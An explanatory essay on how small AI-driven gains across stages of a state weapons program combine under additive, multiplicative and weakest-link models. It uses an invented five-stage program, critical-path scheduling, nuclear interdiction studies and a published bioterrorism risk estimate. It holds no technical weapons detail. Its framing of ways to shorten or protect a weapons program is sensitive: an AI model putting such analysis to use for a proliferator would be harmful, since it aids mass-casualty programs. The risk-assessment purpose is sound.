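# Additive, Multiplicative and Weakest-Link Models of How Small Speedups Combine in a Weapons Program

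## A weapons program as a chain of stages, and three ways gains can combine

A state weapons program is a government's organised effort to develop, produce and field a weapon, usually over many years and often in secret. It passes through a series of stages, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system might help a little with each, for example by speeding up a calculation, lowering the cost of a purchase or reducing waste on a production line. The combined effect of these small gains is less obvious. Suppose AI takes 20 percent off the time that every stage needs, or raises every stage's performance by 25 percent. The program might then be 25 percent better or three times better, depending on how the gains combine. If AI helps every stage except the one that holds the program back, the program might be no better at all.

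Each answer follows from a different rule for combining stages: a sum, a product or a minimum. The choice of rule matters because AI companies try to say in advance how much help to a weapons program is too much. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns a "well-resourced team". Whether a model that improves every stage by a quarter crosses such a threshold depends on how the gains combine.

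### What a state program consists of

The secret Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs of the twentieth century differed widely in size. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the Soviet program at about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities, and the Iraqi program at about 500 people. Both drew on resources that only a government has. They worked to five-year plans, and the 1987 Soviet plan had a billion dollars in funding. Trade ministries covertly bought equipment for them. Much of the Soviet work took place inside a civilian organisation, many of whose plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical goods, while Iraq presented its research as agricultural.

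Secrecy hampered the Soviet program. Managers sorted scientists into four levels of clearance and told newcomers not to mix with the laboratories next door, and few people learned the full scope of the work even in their own institute. By the mid-1980s, Iraq was recruiting more for loyalty to the ruling party than for grades or technical skill. When the Soviet economy collapsed in 1991, funding cuts all but halted the Soviet program.

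None of these troubles is a lack of technical knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded from past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, that a state can gather the information and expertise a weapon requires and still fail to produce it.

### How a state differs from a lone actor

Public discussion of AI and weapons often focuses on the individual with bad intentions and little training. An essay in TIME argued that this focus on a "lone wolf" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined.

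A lone actor's first problem is a lack of knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts three grades of actor from a book by Ouagrham-Gormley. Novices have a general education but no relevant practice, sub-experts know the discipline but have never worked on a weapon, and experts have both the theory and the practice. The less an actor knows at the start, the more knowledge AI has to supply, and the more a new model can change what the actor can attempt.

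Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect people who already work in the relevant field to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. They expect a smaller relative gain for states, which can hire such experts and so start from a high level. The absolute gain could still be larger, because a state can combine a modest improvement with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced facilities.

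Both can be true, as a made-up example shows. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A state program whose chance rises from 40 to 50 percent gains ten percentage points, though its chance has grown by a factor of only 1.25.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, came to a similar view after a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The experts they interviewed expected states with skilled staff, money and their own classified data to gain the most, through faster research, smoother production and perhaps a lower risk of detection. Bureaucratic inertia could reduce those gains, because the people who build AI systems and the people who know weapons rarely work in the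 same teams. Non-state actors would mainly get easier access to basic information. These findings are opinions, and most core questions had 17 to 53 respondents, the majority from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka also warned that the pace of AI development could quickly change the assessment.

Direct measurement would be better, but little of it is public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states use AI. Researchers outside government tend to test harmless substitute tasks, because studying the real ones might break national law or a treaty. Anyone without access to classified data therefore has to estimate the effect on a whole program from evidence about single tasks, which requires a rule for combining gains.

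### Stages, uplift and the four dimensions

A stage is a step that a program must complete, by one route or another, to succeed. Bajema and Zarka divide weapons development into five stages: research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. They argue that a program must master all five, so help with the early ones does not by itself yield a weapon.

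Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, also uses five steps, from the first idea to the weapon's use, but concedes that this may oversimplify because some real plans would skip steps. Walsh also assumed that AI tools were not yet mature enough to replace a step reliably or to make a later one unnecessary. If that assumption stops holding, a tool could remove a step altogether, which is a different kind of gain from doing the step faster.

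Uplift is how much better an actor does with AI than without it. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as AI's ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, while Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to the less skilled and call help to advanced actors "raising the ceiling". The wider sense, which covers both, suits a state program better, provided the baseline is right. Uplift studies often compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, but a state's baseline is its own institutes, staff and software without AI, which is much harder to improve on.

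Uplift is easiest to handle as a ratio, arranged so that a number above 1 means an improvement for the program. It can occur along four dimensions:

- Time is how long a stage takes. Uplift in time has its own name, speedup: the time without AI divided by the time with AI. A stage that shrinks from ten months to eight has a speedup of 10 / 8 = 1.25, so a 20 percent cut in time and a 25 percent gain in speed are the same thing.
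- Cost is the money, labour and material that a stage consumes. Halving it is an uplift of 2.
- Scale is how much a stage can produce or process in a given period.
- Concealment is how well the program stays hidden. Its measure is the discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that outsiders detect the program, and here a lower number helps the program.

AI may also raise the chance that a stage succeeds. A stage can fail even if it is quick, cheap and well hidden.

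The uplift of a stage can differ from the uplift of the people who work in it. A team that writes up its results twice as fast may wait just as long for the next results. Anthropic makes the same distinction for AI research in a footnote to its policy, where it says that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

### Sum, product and minimum

The additive model sums the time spent on each stage, so each gain counts in proportion to its stage's share of the total. If five ten-month stages each shrink to eight months, the total falls from 50 months to 40, a speedup of 50 / 40 = 1.25.

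In the multiplicative model, the total is a product over stages, so proportional gains at different stages multiply. Five gains of 25%, each at a different stage, multiply the total by 1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05.

The weakest-link model sets the total equal to the value of the worst stage, so gains at other stages don't change it. Suppose four stages can each process 20 units a year and the fifth can process only 10. If AI raises those four to 25, the total is still 10 units a year.

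That result depends on AI not improving the worst stage. If AI improved every stage by a quarter, including the worst, the total would rise by a quarter under both the weakest-link and additive models. The two models give different results only when gains are uneven, which is likely in a real program because AI is much better at digital work than at physical work.

Walsh published a calculation with a similar threefold result. It used scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Walsh treated the scores as the chance of success at each step and multiplied the five. The chance of completing the whole chain was about 0.5 percent without the chatbot and 1.7 percent with it, more than triple, although the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between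 the groups. Walsh offered the calculation as a theoretical exercise. The figures do not estimate real risk, because a score for a written plan is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry the plan out, but they do show how strongly multiplication can magnify small differences.

The length of the chain also affects which actors complete it. *Who Should We Fear More* models a world with many weak actors and few powerful ones, in which an actor's chance at each step rises with its power. When the chain is long, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. For example, an actor with a 90 percent chance at each of five steps completes them all 59 percent of the time, while one with a 50 percent chance at each step does so 3 percent of the time. With only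 one step, their chances would be 90 and 50 percent.

### An invented program

The three models are easier to compare when applied to the same program. The program below is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. The letters do not represent any particular activity or weapon.

| Stage | Time (months) | Cost (units of money) | Chance of success | Capacity (units of output a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
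| A | 6 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 0.8 | 15 |
| C | 36 | 60 | 0.3 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 0.6 | 10 |
| E | 6 | 10 | 0.8 | 12 |

Each stage's chance of success assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. The stages take 72 months and cost 100 units when run one after another. The discovery rate for the whole program is 0.10 a year, which means that outsiders have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the program in any year it starts still hidden.

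Stage C is the slowest, the most expensive, the least likely to succeed and the smallest in capacity. In a real program, the slowest stage might be cheap, and the most expensive one might be routine. Because Stage C is the worst in every column here, two models cannot give different results merely because each uses a column with a different worst stage.

The columns combine by different rules. Months add up if each stage starts when the previous one ends, and money adds up whether or not the stages overlap. Chances of success multiply, because the program needs every stage to work. Yearly output cannot exceed the smallest capacity in the chain. The three models may therefore each be right about a different quantity, and a claim that AI makes a program 25 percent better is unclear unless it specifies which quantity improves.

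How gains combine depends on how the stages are arranged as well as on the quantity being measured. The durations of stages that run in parallel do not add up, and a second route around a difficult stage changes the odds of getting past it. The discovery rate applies to every stage for as long as the program lasts, so it does not belong in any single row of the table.

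## The additive model: time and cost along the critical path

In the additive model, saving a month on any stage shortens the whole program by a month, provided that the stages run one after another. The time a given speedup saves depends on how long the stage originally took, so making a short stage ten times faster can save less time than making a long one slightly faster.

### Stages in sequence

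Call the durations of the stages t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, and their total T. If AI speeds up stage i by a factor sᵢ, that stage takes tᵢ/sᵢ. With fᵢ = tᵢ/T as each stage's share of the original time, the overall speedup S is:

S = T / (t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ) = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

In computing, this rule is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share, so the rest limits the gain.

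If AI speeds up a single stage that takes a share f of the time by a factor of s, the formula becomes S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s). As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Speeding up a stage that takes a tenth of the time can make the program at most 1.11 times faster, even if AI completes that stage instantly.

The five stages of the invented program take 6, 12, 36, 12 and 6 months. If AI makes every stage 1.25 times faster, the total falls from 72 months to 57.6, so the overall speedup is also 1.25. The number of stages makes no difference, because their shares of the total time always add up to 1. Multiplying the five gains gives 3.05, which overstates the time speedup because each gain shortens only its own stage.

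Suppose AI speeds up every stage except Stage C, perhaps because Stage C consists mostly of physical work. The other four stages shrink from 36 months to 28.8, the program takes 64.8 months, and the overall speedup is 1.11. Even if those four stages took no time, the program would still need 36 months for Stage C, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.

Repeated speedups face the same limit. Doubling the speed of the other four stages saves 18 months, doubling it again saves 9, and a third doubling saves 4.5. The program then takes 40.5 months, and Stage C accounts for 89 percent of that time, up from 50 percent at the start. A 1.25-fold speedup of C would make this shortened program 1.22 times faster, compared with 1.11 times for the original program.

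Stage C is the binding step because it takes the longest, but speeding up the other stages also saves time. Speeding up C alone by a factor of 1.25 saves 7.2 months, as much as speeding up the other four stages by the same factor. If AI made C more than three times faster, C would take less than 12 months, and B and D would become the binding steps.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. A government that used its faster stages to pursue a larger arsenal might finish no sooner than before.

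### Costs

The same rule applies to cost, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, a founding paper of modern project planning, Kelley and Walker (1959) calculated a project's cost by adding up the costs of its jobs.

The invented program costs 100 units, of which Stage C takes 60. A cost uplift of 1.25 at every stage reduces the total to 80 units, an overall uplift of 1.25. If every stage except C gets that uplift, the total is 92 units and the overall uplift is 1.09. Even if the other stages cost nothing, C would still cost 60 units, so the overall uplift cannot exceed 1.67. This limit is lower than the limit of 2 for time because C takes up a larger share of the program's cost than of its duration. Any spending on the AI itself is added to the total.

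### Tasks in parallel

Kelley, of the computer maker Remington Rand, and Walker, of the chemical company DuPont, developed the critical path method in the late 1950s for projects in which some work can overlap. A planner divides the project into tasks, usually much smaller than the stages of the invented program, and records how long each takes and which others it depends on.

The calculation then runs through the project twice. Going forward, the planner works out the earliest date on which each task can start, which is when the last of the tasks it depends on finishes. Going backward from the end, the planner works out the latest date on which each task can finish without delaying the project. If a task has more time available between those two dates than it needs, the surplus is its slack, which Kelley and Walker called float. At least one chain of tasks has no slack from start to finish.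 That chain is the critical path, and the project takes as long as the tasks along it:

project time = the largest sum of durations along any chain of dependent tasks

Suppose the invented program can overlap some of its stages. B and C can both start once A is complete, D follows B, and E needs the results of both C and D. Stage A ends in month 6. C then runs until month 42, while B runs until month 18 and D until month 30. E has to wait for C, so the program ends in month 48. B and D share 12 months of slack, so if B finishes 12 months late, D has none left.

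| Change | In sequence (months) | Speedup | With overlap (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1.00 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Every stage 1.25 times faster | 57.6 | 1.25 | 38.4 | 1.25 |
| Every stage except C 1.25 times faster | 64.8 | 1.11 | 45.6 | 1.05 |
| Only C 1.25 times faster | 64.8 | 1.11 | 40.8 | 1.18 |
| B and D take no time | 48 | 1.50 | 48 | 1.00 |
| C takes no time | 36 | 2.00 | 36 | 1.33 |

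Making B and D instantaneous removes 24 months of work. This cuts the sequential program's schedule by a third but saves no time in the overlapping one, because E still cannot start until C finishes. Amdahl's law still applies along the critical path, as long as the same path stays critical. C takes up 36 of that path's 48 months, or 75 percent, and B and D take up none.

The critical path can change as tasks get shorter. If AI makes C 1.5 times faster, C takes 24 months, the same as B and D together, and the program takes 36. Speeding up C alone any further doesn't shorten the program, because the chain through B and D now determines when the program ends.

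Speeding up parallel branches together can therefore save more time than the sum of the savings from speeding up each one alone. Making C three times faster saves 12 months by itself, while making only B and D twice as fast saves nothing. Doing both cuts each branch to 12 months and the program to 24, a saving of 24 months. An analyst who tested one branch at a time and added the results would find only 12 of those 24 months.

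The overlap itself saved 24 months, a speedup of 1.5, though no stage ran faster. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, calls this fast tracking in *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*. It warns that running tasks side by side when they belong in sequence can lower quality and add risk.

Better planning can save a lot of time. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recalled in *The origins of CPM* that the critical path method cut average downtime for overhauls at one DuPont plant by about 25 percent. AI might help a badly organised program in the same way. A state that already plans with such methods, which have been standard for decades, would have less to gain.

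### Buying time with resources

A manager can also shorten a task by adding people, equipment or overtime, which planners call crashing. In Kelley and Walker's model, each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter crash duration, which more spending cannot reduce. Each week saved between the two adds to the job's cost.

The cheapest way to shorten a project is to start with the critical job that costs least to speed up. As that job gets shorter, other jobs also become critical, and the manager has to pay to shorten several at once. Each further week saved therefore costs at least as much as the one before, until no amount of spending can make the project finish sooner.

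Kelley and Walker tried the method on a $10 million construction project at DuPont with 393 jobs. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost. Cutting another two months would have added only 1 percent to the direct costs that vary with the schedule, because only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical and the rest needed no speeding up. Seven of the 156 design and delivery dates were critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had overlooked three of those seven.

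In the 1989 article, Walker called the usual response to delay, spending more on every task, "commonplace and stupid". That judgement depends on labour being expensive. If AI speeds up tasks at little cost, managers can apply it everywhere without knowing which tasks are critical. Most of the time saved would only add slack, but the critical tasks would speed up too.

AI could make crashing cheaper, or it could reduce the crash duration, the minimum time an activity can take. Cheaper crashing may be enough for a poor program to finish sooner, but a well-funded program that has already paid for every possible reduction will finish sooner only if crash durations fall.

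Work off the critical path can still affect the finishing date when tasks need the same scarce people. Kelley and Walker describe a schedule that needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and fitting the work to eight lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. In such a case, AI that saves labour on a task with slack can free staff for a critical one. Money saved on other tasks can also be spent on shortening critical ones. If AI cuts the cost of every stage except C by 20 percent, the invented program saves 8 units. If shortening Stage C costs 2 units per month, those savings can pay to shorten it by four months.

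### A nuclear project with 200 tasks

The invented program is small enough to check by hand, but the same method works on larger ones. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) applied it to a detailed case study of a state that secretly builds a first small batch of nuclear weapons. They asked how an outside power could delay the project most, given that the state would notice and adjust its plans. Their network has about 200 tasks and 600 dependencies, and the state can choose among three routes to one of the milestones. The state is hypothetical and the costs are fictitious, so the results show how such a schedule behaves but can't be used to estimate the timeline of any real program.

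If left undisturbed, the project takes 260 weeks, or five years, whether the budget is $380 million, $480 million or unlimited. The choice of route also makes little difference to the time. When the state speeds up each route as far as possible, the three take between 192 and 196 weeks, although the most expensive costs almost three times as much as the cheapest.

When Brown and colleagues modeled a state that buys its fissile material instead of producing it, the project still took 208 weeks. That saved 52 weeks, a fifth of the original total, even though producing the material is usually seen as the main hurdle in such a project.

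The saving is so small because the state can do other preparation while it produces the material. About 68 weeks of work remain once the material is ready, so buying it would cut a strictly sequential project to 68 weeks, a speedup of 3.8. But that remaining work also depends on the other preparation, which takes about 140 weeks. With the material in hand, the preparation becomes the critical path, and the project still takes about 140 + 68 = 208 weeks.

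These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect if the project is simplified to two parallel branches followed by a final 68 weeks. Producing the material takes 192 weeks and the other preparation takes 140. Speeding up production shortens the project only up to a factor of 1.37, when production also takes 140 weeks. Speeding up everything except production by 1.25 shortens the project only to about 246 weeks, an overall speedup of 1.06.

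If AI made every task 1.25 times faster, however, the project would take 260 / 1.25 = 208 weeks. This modest improvement across the whole project would save as much time as removing its main hurdle. But AI would have to speed up every critical task, including the physical ones. Because the schedule is already as short as money can make it, AI would have to reduce the tasks' minimum durations.

### Delays and the value of slack

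Brown and colleagues use a small made-up schedule to show that the best task to delay can lie off the critical path. Military planners who saw the problem usually assumed that the best tasks were on it. In the schedule, each task on the critical path takes four weeks, and an outsider can delay it by two, which delays the project by two weeks. Another task, off the critical path, takes 12 weeks, and an outsider can delay it by six. Because that task has two weeks of slack, the project is delayed by four weeks, twice as long as when a critical-path task is delayed.

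Speeding up a task that has slack only gives it more slack, so the project finishes on the same date however much faster the 12-week task becomes. A long enough delay, however, would use up the task's slack and put it on the critical path.

The extra slack can still protect the project. If AI cut the 12-week task to eight weeks, its slack would grow from two weeks to six, and the outsider's six-week delay would not change the finish date. AI that does not shorten an undisturbed schedule could therefore help a state withstand sanctions, sabotage or its own mistakes.

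Better planning gives less protection when a delay hits work the state cannot avoid. In the larger case study, the two most damaging delays lengthen the project from 260 weeks to 356 if the state does not adapt. If the state knows about the delays in advance, it can switch routes and move resources, but the project still takes 348 weeks. One kind of task occurs in all three routes, and every interdiction plan the algorithm selected included it. With two delays, raising the budget from $380 million to $480 million saves only about ten weeks out of 350.

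Finding the most damaging delays can require heavy computation. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) showed that the problem is fairly easy when the project has only one route and can't speed up its tasks. It becomes much harder when the project can respond by speeding up tasks or changing routes. In a large network, an analyst can't assume that the longest tasks matter most.

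### When durations are uncertain

All these calculations assume that the task list is complete, that durations and dependencies are known, and that every task eventually succeeds. A real program may discover new tasks. Its planners may also have missed a dependency, and GAO's *Ten Best Practices* treats unreasonably large slack as a possible sign of that. Saving time on a task with that much slack might therefore still matter.

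AI could also make a stage unnecessary, though Walsh assumed it could not yet do so. Removing a stage would have the same effect on the schedule as making it instantaneous. A new method that also removed the need for other stages would save more.

Uncertain durations tend to make projects late, especially where parallel branches meet. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that must both finish before a building is complete. If the tests are independent and each has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. A third such test lowers the chance to 22 percent. On one Coast Guard ship, 57 chains of work converged on a single milestone.

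PERT, a technique the US Navy developed in the late 1950s, allows for uncertain durations. It estimates a stage's average duration as (o + 4m + p) / 6, where o is an optimistic duration, m the most likely one and p a pessimistic one. If Stage C would take 24 months at best, 33 most likely and 60 at worst, its estimated average is 36 months. Gutin (2012), in *Dynamic interdiction games on PERT networks*, called such estimates very rough. They rest on the assumptions that durations are independent and that the path that is longest on average will always be the longest.

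The overlapping version of the invented program shows what the second assumption leaves out. Suppose Stage C is equally likely to take 24 or 48 months, and B and D together are equally likely to take 16 or 32. The averages are still 36 and 24. But in one case out of four, C takes 24 months while B and D take 32, so B and D determine when the program finishes. The program therefore takes 50 months on average, two more than in the fixed schedule.

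Speeding up B and D by a factor of 1.25 now cuts the average by 1.6 months, to 48.4, whereas the same speedup saved nothing in the fixed schedule. Further speedup adds little, because the average would still be 48 months if B and D took no time. Uncertainty therefore weakens the rule that time saved on a task with slack is worthless, though C remains the binding step by a wide margin.

Later versions of the project-delay model treat task durations as random. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) models a nuclear project in which the outside power can wait to see how the work goes before it acts. Its attempts to delay a task may fail, and the state running the project can spend limited resources to catch up. No path is certain to be critical, so the best task to delay or speed up can change as the project unfolds.

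To keep the calculation manageable, Gutin and colleagues assume that durations are memoryless, meaning a task's chance of finishing in the next week does not depend on how long it has already been running. That may suit research that could succeed on any attempt, but it suits construction less well, since an almost complete building is more likely to be ready next week than one that was just started.

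Failed attempts can lengthen a program far more than ordinary delays. Stage C of the invented program has a 0.3 chance of success. If the program could repeat the stage until it worked, with the same odds and the same 36 months each time, it would need 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average, or 120 months. Raising the chance of success by a factor of 1.25, to 0.375, would cut the average to 96 months, and so would making each attempt 1.25 times faster. Doing both would cut it to 76.8 months, a speedup of 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. The speedups from better odds and faster attempts therefore multiply within a stage, even though the durations of separate stages add.

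## The multiplicative model: chances of success at successive stages

The multiplicative model concerns the chance that a program gets through all of its stages. A schedule assumes that every stage eventually works, but some never do, because the money runs out, the government loses interest or the chosen method turns out to be a dead end. In this model, small gains at different stages compound, whereas months saved along a single path only add up.

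### The chain rule

Imagine 100 similar programs with two stages each. Ninety of them complete the first stage, and 72 of those 90 complete the second. The share that completes both is 72/100, which equals 90/100 × 72/90, or 0.9 × 0.8. The 0.8 is a conditional probability: it counts only the programs that reached the second stage. Each further stage adds another factor of the same kind, and the result is the chain rule of probability:

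P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing stage 1, p₂ is the chance of completing stage 2 given that stage 1 succeeded, and pₙ is the chance of completing the last stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded.

The stages of a program don't have to be independent for their chances of success to be multiplied, although textbooks often illustrate multiplication with independent events such as coin tosses. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however strongly one stage affects the next. An analyst assumes independence only when replacing a stage's chance of success given success at the earlier stages with its general chance of success.

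Stage D of the invented program shows the difference. Its 0.6 is the chance for a program that has already completed A, B and C. Suppose that only 40 percent of all programs, good and bad, could manage Stage D if someone handed them the results of the first three. An analyst who used 0.4 would get a total of 6.9 percent. The correct figure is:

P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.104

The invented program therefore has a 10.4 percent chance of success, although four of its five stages are more likely to succeed than fail. If AI raises each stage's chance by a tenth, so that A goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and C from 0.3 to 0.33, the program's chance rises by a factor of 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61, to 16.7 percent.

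Improving two stages together also raises the overall chance of success by more than the sum of the separate gains. Raising Stage C from 0.3 to 0.45 adds 5.2 percentage points, and so does raising Stage D from 0.6 to 0.9. Making both improvements adds 13 points, because more programs reach Stage D and benefit from the better odds there.

### Headroom

Gains can compound only up to a limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Improving a stage that has a chance p of success can multiply the program's chance of success by at most 1/p. That maximum is about 3.3 for Stage C, which has a 30% chance of success, but only 1.1 for Stage A, which has a 90% chance.

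| Stage | Chance of success | Headroom (1/p) | Chance after a 10% gain | Chance after doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Whole program | 0.104 | 9.65 | 0.167 | 0.259 |

Some combinations of gains are impossible because no stage's chance of success can exceed 100 percent. Five gains of 25 percent would multiply the overall chance by 3.05, but in the invented program they would raise Stage A's chance to 112.5 percent. With Stage A capped at 100 percent, the overall chance rises to 28.1 percent, about 2.7 times its original value.

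A given proportional gain at any stage has the same effect on the program's overall chance of success, but Stage C has the most room for improvement. If AI made Stage C certain and left the other four stages unchanged, the program would succeed 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if AI made the other four certain and left C unchanged.

Analysts often measure improvement in odds, which have no ceiling. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling them gives 8 to 1, a chance of 0.89. Doubling the odds at all five stages raises the program's chance of success from 10.4 to 25.9 percent, a factor of 2.5 rather than 2⁵ = 32. The gain is smaller because doubling the odds almost doubles the chance of success only at a very unlikely stage, while at a likely stage it mostly removes failures that were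 already rare.

This is why multiplication can produce such large ratios for beginners. In Walsh's calculation, the chatbot more than tripled the chance of completing a five-step chain by raising the average chance per step from only about 35 percent to 44 percent, an average relative gain of 28 percent per step. An actor who starts at 90 percent per step can't gain 28 percent at any step. Such an actor already has a 59 percent chance of completing all five, and perfect help would multiply that by 1.7.

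For a competent state program, the multiplicative model allows at most a modest ratio, unless the program usually fails at a particular stage or has far more than five stages.

### Longer chains

Each stage of a real program contains many smaller steps. A program with 32 steps, each with a 0.90 chance of success, would complete them all 3.4 percent of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 0.99 would increase that to 72.5 percent, 21 times as high. With five steps, the same improvement would raise the chance of completing them all from 59 to 95 percent, a factor of 1.6.

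An actor that looks reliable at every step can therefore still have much room to improve its overall chance of success. It needs a 97.9 percent success rate at each step to have an even chance of completing 32 steps. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would look like a small improvement in a test of any single step, but over 32 steps it turns near-certain failure into probable success. Trials are needed to determine whether AI systems can be this reliable over many steps.

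The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice, however, and describing a program in more detail doesn't make it less likely to succeed. If Stage C has a 0.3 chance of success and consists of ten steps, the conditional chances of those steps have to multiply to 0.3, so they average about 0.89. An analyst who splits the stage into ten steps and gives each a chance of 0.7 lowers the estimate for Stage C from 0.3 to about 0.03 without having learned anything new about it.

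The calculation also treats every failure as final. That assumption fits an actor with only one chance, but a state can often repeat a failed step. If a step works 90 percent of the time and the program can try it twice, with the same odds each time, the chance of getting past it is 99 percent. Allowing a second try at every step would therefore raise the 32-step chain's chance of success as much as improving each step from 0.90 to 0.99. A program that already has the time and money to repeat failed steps gains less from help in avoiding failures, though that help would still save the time the repeats take.

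### A worked case with lone actors

The fullest public attempt to turn AI test results into a risk estimate is a chain of this kind. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six parameters:

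actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × damages = expected deaths a year

The first parameter is the number of people with enough education and money to try. Laboratory success is the share of them who could do the scientific work under good conditions, and operational success is the share of those who could also do it in the real world without being stopped. Radicalization is the share who would try in a given year. Escalation is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and damages are the deaths that would follow.

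Righetti estimated the first four separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The AI scenario assumes that a system passes two tests. It raises the share of science graduates who succeed at a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points, and it helps them write operational plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The central estimates are as follows, with the three groups in the order doctorates, bachelor's degrees, others:

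| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | unchanged |
| Laboratory success | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Operational success | 67%; 26%; 26% | unchanged |
| Radicalization, per million people a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | unchanged |
| Damages | 2.5 million deaths | unchanged |

In this scenario the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the annual chance is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with AI, so the top of the range without AI is above the central estimate with AI.

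In the scenario, the chance of operational success stays the same even though the AI helps with operations. The people who can do the laboratory work today are unusually able, which also helps them with later steps. Once AI lets less able people through the laboratory stage, the average person who reaches the operational stage is less able too. Righetti assumed that this roughly cancels the AI's direct help. In any chain, help at one stage changes who reaches the next, so the conditional chance of success there may fall. An analyst who multiplies gains measured at separate stages will then overstate the total.

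The change in radicalization rests on a judgement that more people would try if they knew their chances were better. Multiplying the central estimates gives 0.16 percent without AI and 1.1 percent with it, close to the published figures. With the laboratory gains alone, the result would be about 0.7 percent, or 4.2 times the figure without AI. The assumed increase in attempts accounts for the remaining factor of 1.65.

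Multiplying out each group separately also shows that most of the growth in risk comes from people without doctorates. People with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI but a fifth with it. AI doubles their chance of success in the laboratory, while that of the other groups grows tenfold or more from a very low base.

Righetti also varied the estimates for science graduates one at a time. Raising their chance of laboratory success to 10 percent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, because the other parameters still limited the total. Raising their radicalization rate to one per million left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes together raised them above 100,000. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed likewise thought that no single technical barrier stops every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes.

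In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous agents. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises only a little more, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because Righetti raised the damages from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths. An increase in the scale of harm can therefore account for most of the rise in a product even when the chance of success hardly changes.

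Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which is lower than Righetti's estimate but a similar proportional increase. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own, so this similarity is weaker support than it would be if they had worked independently. They also disagreed widely, and on some parameters their ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty grew along the chain, from a range of about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the risk of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

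The sevenfold increase does not apply to a state program. Righetti set state programs aside as needing separate analysis, and chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to help. The number of actors and the rate of attempts also lose their meaning as parameters when the actor is a single government that has already decided to build a weapon.

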